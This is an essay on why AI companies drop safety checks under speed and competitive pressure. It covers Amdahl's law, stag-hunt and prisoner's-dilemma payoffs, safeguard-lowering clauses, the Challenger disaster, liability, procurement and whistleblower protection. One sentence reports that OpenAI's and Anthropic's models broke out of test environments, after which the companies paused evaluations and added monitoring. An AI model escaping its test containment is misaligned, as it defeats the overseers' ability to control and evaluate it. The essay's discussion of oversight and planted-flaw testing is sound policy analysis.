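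The people who can fix a problem need to see the test results. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that after undercover tests of airport checkpoints in 2025, the homeland security department classified a key finding as top secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The inspector general asked for wider access and got no answer. By March 2026 the TSA still hadn't given its formal response, which was due within 90 days of the report's release in November.

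Testers need more than access, because the weaknesses they find may go unresolved. Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspection office referred nine weaknesses from its undercover tests to a new process for fixing them. GAO found that the agency had formally resolved none of them and sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should begin.

This suggests that an AI company should tell reviewers soon after each test which planted flaws they missed. It should give the full results to its board and a public authority, along with who is responsible for each repair and when it is due. The company could safely publish the number of tests, the share of flaws missed and the number of overdue repairs. The public doesn't need a list of the flaws that get past reviewers, which would mostly help attackers.

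## What keeps checks in place when they cost time and money?

A test with planted flaws can show managers that a check has stopped working, but they still have to want to repair it, and faster AI makes the time spent on checks look larger. Suppose a company takes 100 days to prepare a new version of its software, including 10 days of checks by people. AI agents then do the other 90 days' work 20 times as fast, in 4.5 days. If the checks still take 10 days, the whole process takes 14.5 days, which is about 6.9 times as fast as before. If the checks were also 20 times as fast, it would take 5 days.

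Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If checks take a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* at 10%, the factor stays below 10 however fast the agents become. The reviewers work as fast as before, but their share of the schedule has risen from 10% to 69%. Dropping the checks would once have made the company 11% faster. Now it would make the company more than three times as fast, so the temptation to drop them is much greater.

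Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the law to the company's own work and calls human code review a new bottleneck. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers reviewed all of it in the same number of hours, each line would get an eighth of the attention. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it is useful but would have missed most of them.

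*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a company study in which Anthropic's agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Making the agents twice as fast would therefore shorten a session by only a tenth. One employee spoke of "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

An AI agent can wait a long time for a person who isn't checking its work. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses coding-agent sessions, found that human time made up 91.6% of the sessions' total length. But half of the replies came within about 86 seconds, while the longest gap lasted about 31 days, so much of the idle time comes from sessions that people left open for hours or days.

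A company should look for the same thing in its release process before it shortens any reading. Suppose the files wait for a free reviewer for 8 of the 10 checking days. If the company hires enough reviewers to cut that wait to one day, the process takes 7.5 days, which makes it 13 times as fast as it originally was, and the reviewers still read for as long as they did before.

### When a rival might drop its checks

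Some of the delay will remain, and a company that accepts it may worry about a competitor that doesn't. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep a two-week check before every release. In this table of invented payoffs, A's comes first:

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops its checks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both keep their checks, because they have fewer accidents and neither falls behind the other. But if B drops its checks, A does better to drop its own, since 2 is more than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Keeping checks is stable once both companies do it, and so is dropping them.

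A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *q* is the chance that B keeps its checks, A's expected payoff is 4*q* if it keeps its own and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* if it drops them. A should therefore keep its checks only if *q* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want checks can still abandon them because each doubts that the other will keep them. This risk grows with more competitors. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its checks, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

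Exaggerated suspicion would be enough to start this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told *Scoop* that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead (Mills, 2026).

The game is harsher if a company gains most by dropping its checks while its rival keeps them. If the payoff for that is 5 instead of 3, dropping them is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it. In its essay, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits the assurance game. It also warns that anyone who secretly carried on during a pause could inherit the lead, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. My two-week check is probably an assurance game, because such a short delay seldom decides who wins. A long pause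 just before a company expects its AI to start improving itself looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty for dropping checks helps in both games. In the milder game, a penalty of 1 makes keeping checks worthwhile for company A even if it is only one-third sure that company B will keep them too. If the penalty is more than 2, keeping checks is the better choice in either game, even if A expects B to drop them.

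### What companies allow themselves if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a conditional promise of this kind. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

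Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy once had a footnote much like OpenAI's clause. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The company can still go ahead on the argument that its models add little to the industry's risk, though its board and Trust may have to approve.

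A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker can be sensible. If anyone can already download a model that helps people make a weapon, a second company protects few people by withholding a similar one. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful developer in effect sets the standard for all of them. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a newcomer releases a model at 30. One of the three lowers its safeguards to 31, another cites that release and goes to 32, and the last goes to 33. Each is stricter than the company it responded to, but all three are now far below 80.

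OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met the condition, and each cut to its safeguards may add little risk when assessed alone. An outside evaluator should confirm what the rival has done and assess the cuts together. The permission to make cuts should also lapse when the rival repairs its safeguards.

### How skipped steps become normal

Organisations can also lose a check without deciding to drop it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

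Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage them, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the erosion. They did the same when later flights brought worse damage. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, while their idea of acceptable damage kept expanding. She rejected the popular story that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

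In a conference call the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they were expected to prove it was unsafe.

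The shuttle's 24 earlier successful flights gave little reason for confidence, because a run that long can't rule out a failure rate of about 12% per flight, by the same rule used for planted flaws.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, criticised the company's reliance on trial and error when he resigned in October. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI could fairly reply that engineers have always learned from small failures, but Vaughan's study suggests looking at what an organisation changes after one. NASA changed how much damage it considered acceptable. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments this summer, both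 companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). This is a better response than NASA's, provided the companies keep the new monitoring when the next deadline approaches.

At the benefits agency, the drift might start with the ten minutes that caseworkers spend on each file. If a manager cuts the time by a tenth every month and sees no rise in appeals, caseworkers will have less than three minutes after a year. The agency should set a minimum time in advance, and every exception should expire and need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the backlog. A written limit isn't enough on its own. NASA put a formal launch constraint on the seals in 1985 and then waived it for flight after flight.

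### Liability and insurance

A company has more reason to keep a check if it must pay for the harm that follows from dropping it. Liability provides that reason only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a check costs $500 million and removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The check saves the public $1 billion on average. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the check saves the company only $100 million on average, which gives the company a financial reason to skip it. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem.

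Liability may not work well for smaller harms either. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed the research on medical malpractice in 2020, and most studies found no association between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Doctors often can't tell which precaution would have prevented a lawsuit, and AI developers may have the same difficulty.

The EU's new product liability directive at least gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The directive includes software and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It mainly covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate the cleaner for a wrong benefit cut.

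Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium, and an insurer can charge less if the customer keeps its checks. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers. Cyber insurance is closer to the case of AI but has a weaker record. The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done less to improve companies' security than policymakers had hoped.

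An insurer needs a history of losses to work out what a check is worth. Insurers could soon have that history for chatbots that quote the wrong price, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Some insurers would also rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company without cover still has a reason to be careful, but no insurer inspects its work.

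### Buyers and investors

Customers can act faster than courts by refusing to buy a system that lacks the checks they want. An April 2025 US government memorandum requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum practices, including testing, human oversight and a way to appeal, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Evidence from employment suggests that contract conditions can have lasting effects. Conrad Miller (2017) found that the Black share of a workplace's staff grew after it became a federal contractor subject to affirmative-action rules, and kept growing after it stopped being one.

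But procurement strengthens a check only when the buyer wants it, and a large customer can push for fewer limits. In February 2026 the US defence department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

There is good evidence that disclosure to investors can improve safety. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies that own mines to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published them online. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) estimated that this reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by 0.9%. Managers apparently cared more about the violations once their investors would see them.

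The mines reported a government inspector's counts. It is much harder to hold Anthropic to its statement to investors that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions." Investors can sue over a false statement in a share offering, which discourages lies but also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. Regulators could require listed AI companies to report specific figures, such as the share of planted flaws that reviewers missed and the number of releases that went ahead over an internal objection.

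### Protecting and paying the people who object

All these pressures work only if someone inside the company is willing to reveal that it skipped a check. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

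This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that nobody ran a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and skipping the test may be legal unless the company promised the test in its published framework. The EU's protection is broader, because its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

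Legal protection for whistleblowers has often not been enough. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied large corporate frauds in the United States. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important duties. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Rewards therefore seem to help, although the industries differ in other ways. SB 53 offers no reward. A legislature could add one by giving the person who reports that a company has broken its framework a share of the penalty, so that an employee could claim a reward without waiting for a disaster.

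Pay can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens them. A reviewer who holds shares worth several years' salary makes money if a launch succeeds and loses money if her own objection delays it. Mills reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and that he cited this as proof that he no longer gained from the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

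Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) tested how pay affects reviewers by having Indian loan officers judge loan applications under different pay schemes. Strong rewards for loans that performed well led to more careful screening and more profitable decisions, but the effect weakened when officers had to wait for their money. Such rewards would probably work less well for release reviewers, whose mistakes may not come to light for years. Paying a bonus for each objection would be worse, because reviewers would raise more objections regardless of merit. A fixed salary without a launch bonus would be safer, with promotions decided by someone outside the product teams.

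### Rules for every competitor

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used ice hockey to explain why people may want a rule that forces them to do something they won't do on their own. A player may leave his helmet off because he expects it to put him at a disadvantage, yet vote for a rule that makes everyone wear one. For the same reason, an AI company could be sincere when it asks for regulation while racing its rivals.

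Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He also points out that companies could currently face antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to hold back. So even if they trusted one another, they might need a law that permits the agreement, though not necessarily one that requires it.

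Such a rule works only if others can see who breaks it. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a credible pause needs agreed conditions for starting and ending it, as well as someone to settle disputes. Checks before a release are easier to enforce because the release is public and a regulator can ask for the approval and the test results. It would be harder to enforce the waiting period Amodei proposed before a company uses a much stronger model internally, because customers don't see that use begin.

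A national rule leaves foreign companies free to continue, and how much this matters depends on how long the rule delays domestic ones. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, a two-week check uses less than a tenth of the lead, while a six-month pause uses all of it. Foreign competition is therefore a much stronger argument against a long national pause than against careful release reviews.

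### The dissent of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A later copy has 1,386 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* explains that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, though some news coverage described this as a call to do so immediately.

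OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Kaplan were among the letter's signers. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her bosses have signed. The letter is good evidence of how widely people inside the companies share the worry, but it doesn't show that any of them could safely oppose an upcoming launch.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September was a sharper protest. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, Fortune reports. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners and "skip steps in the oversight process". The Amdahl calculation gives some reason to believe this informed prediction, but the prediction isn't evidence that a check had already failed.

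Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and said that rushing from launch to launch left too little time for care. He wanted standards as rigorous as those for nuclear plants. If he is right, an extra approval step would do little good, because the same hurried people would carry it out.

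OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company delayed a model release over safety concerns at about that time, which shows that competition doesn't always override safety. Anthropic didn't immediately comment on Coxon's posts when the Associated Press asked, although it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

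### Does leaving help?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more people to follow Coxon. In an open letter to researchers (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that there are real reasons to stay at AI companies, above all better access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that people who put safety first should leave. He has an interest in their leaving, since the letter also recruits for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

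Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues the opposite. He thinks a global pause would be best but may not happen. Without one, the outcome could depend on whether the leading companies care about alignment, have strong alignment teams and are willing to use the time their lead gives them for that research. The companies will be much worse at this if the people who care most have all left.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. The possibility of leaving can also make complaints more powerful, because managers may listen to someone they are afraid of losing. This works only while the person is still there and hard to replace.

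How much a check weakens when members leave depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose a release committee has ten members, each with an independent 30% chance of objecting to a particular bad launch. After the most worried members leave, the average falls to 10%.

| Objections needed to delay the launch | Before the departures | After the departures |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 65% |
| Four | 35% | 1% |

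These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. But the example gives another reason to let a single reviewer trigger a delay, especially at a company that expects to lose some of its critics.

The 2026 departures prompted people inside to speak. Hubinger made his statement in reply to Coxon, and Coxon's resignation led Benton to write about his own move sooner than he had planned. Benton also took his knowledge of Anthropic to an organisation that evaluates it, so his exit may strengthen the outside check. But the companies still lose the experience of the people who left. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, and whoever writes the next safety report will probably know less about what went wrong in the previous 12. People who leave lose access to new evidence, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

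In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described those who stay as nearly resigned to the race continuing and focused on making their own work as safe as possible. If that is common, staying doesn't preserve much of a check either. I expect a reviewer who can still delay a release to do more good by staying, but leaving and explaining why seems better for one whose objections nobody answers.

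A public explanation of an employee's departure shouldn't depend on whether the employee can attract millions of readers. When an auditor resigns from a listed American company, the company must report it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Legislators could apply the same rule to the people who approve AI releases or lead the safety reports. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain Robinson's departure, and he could have corrected its account without writing an essay for *The Atlantic*.
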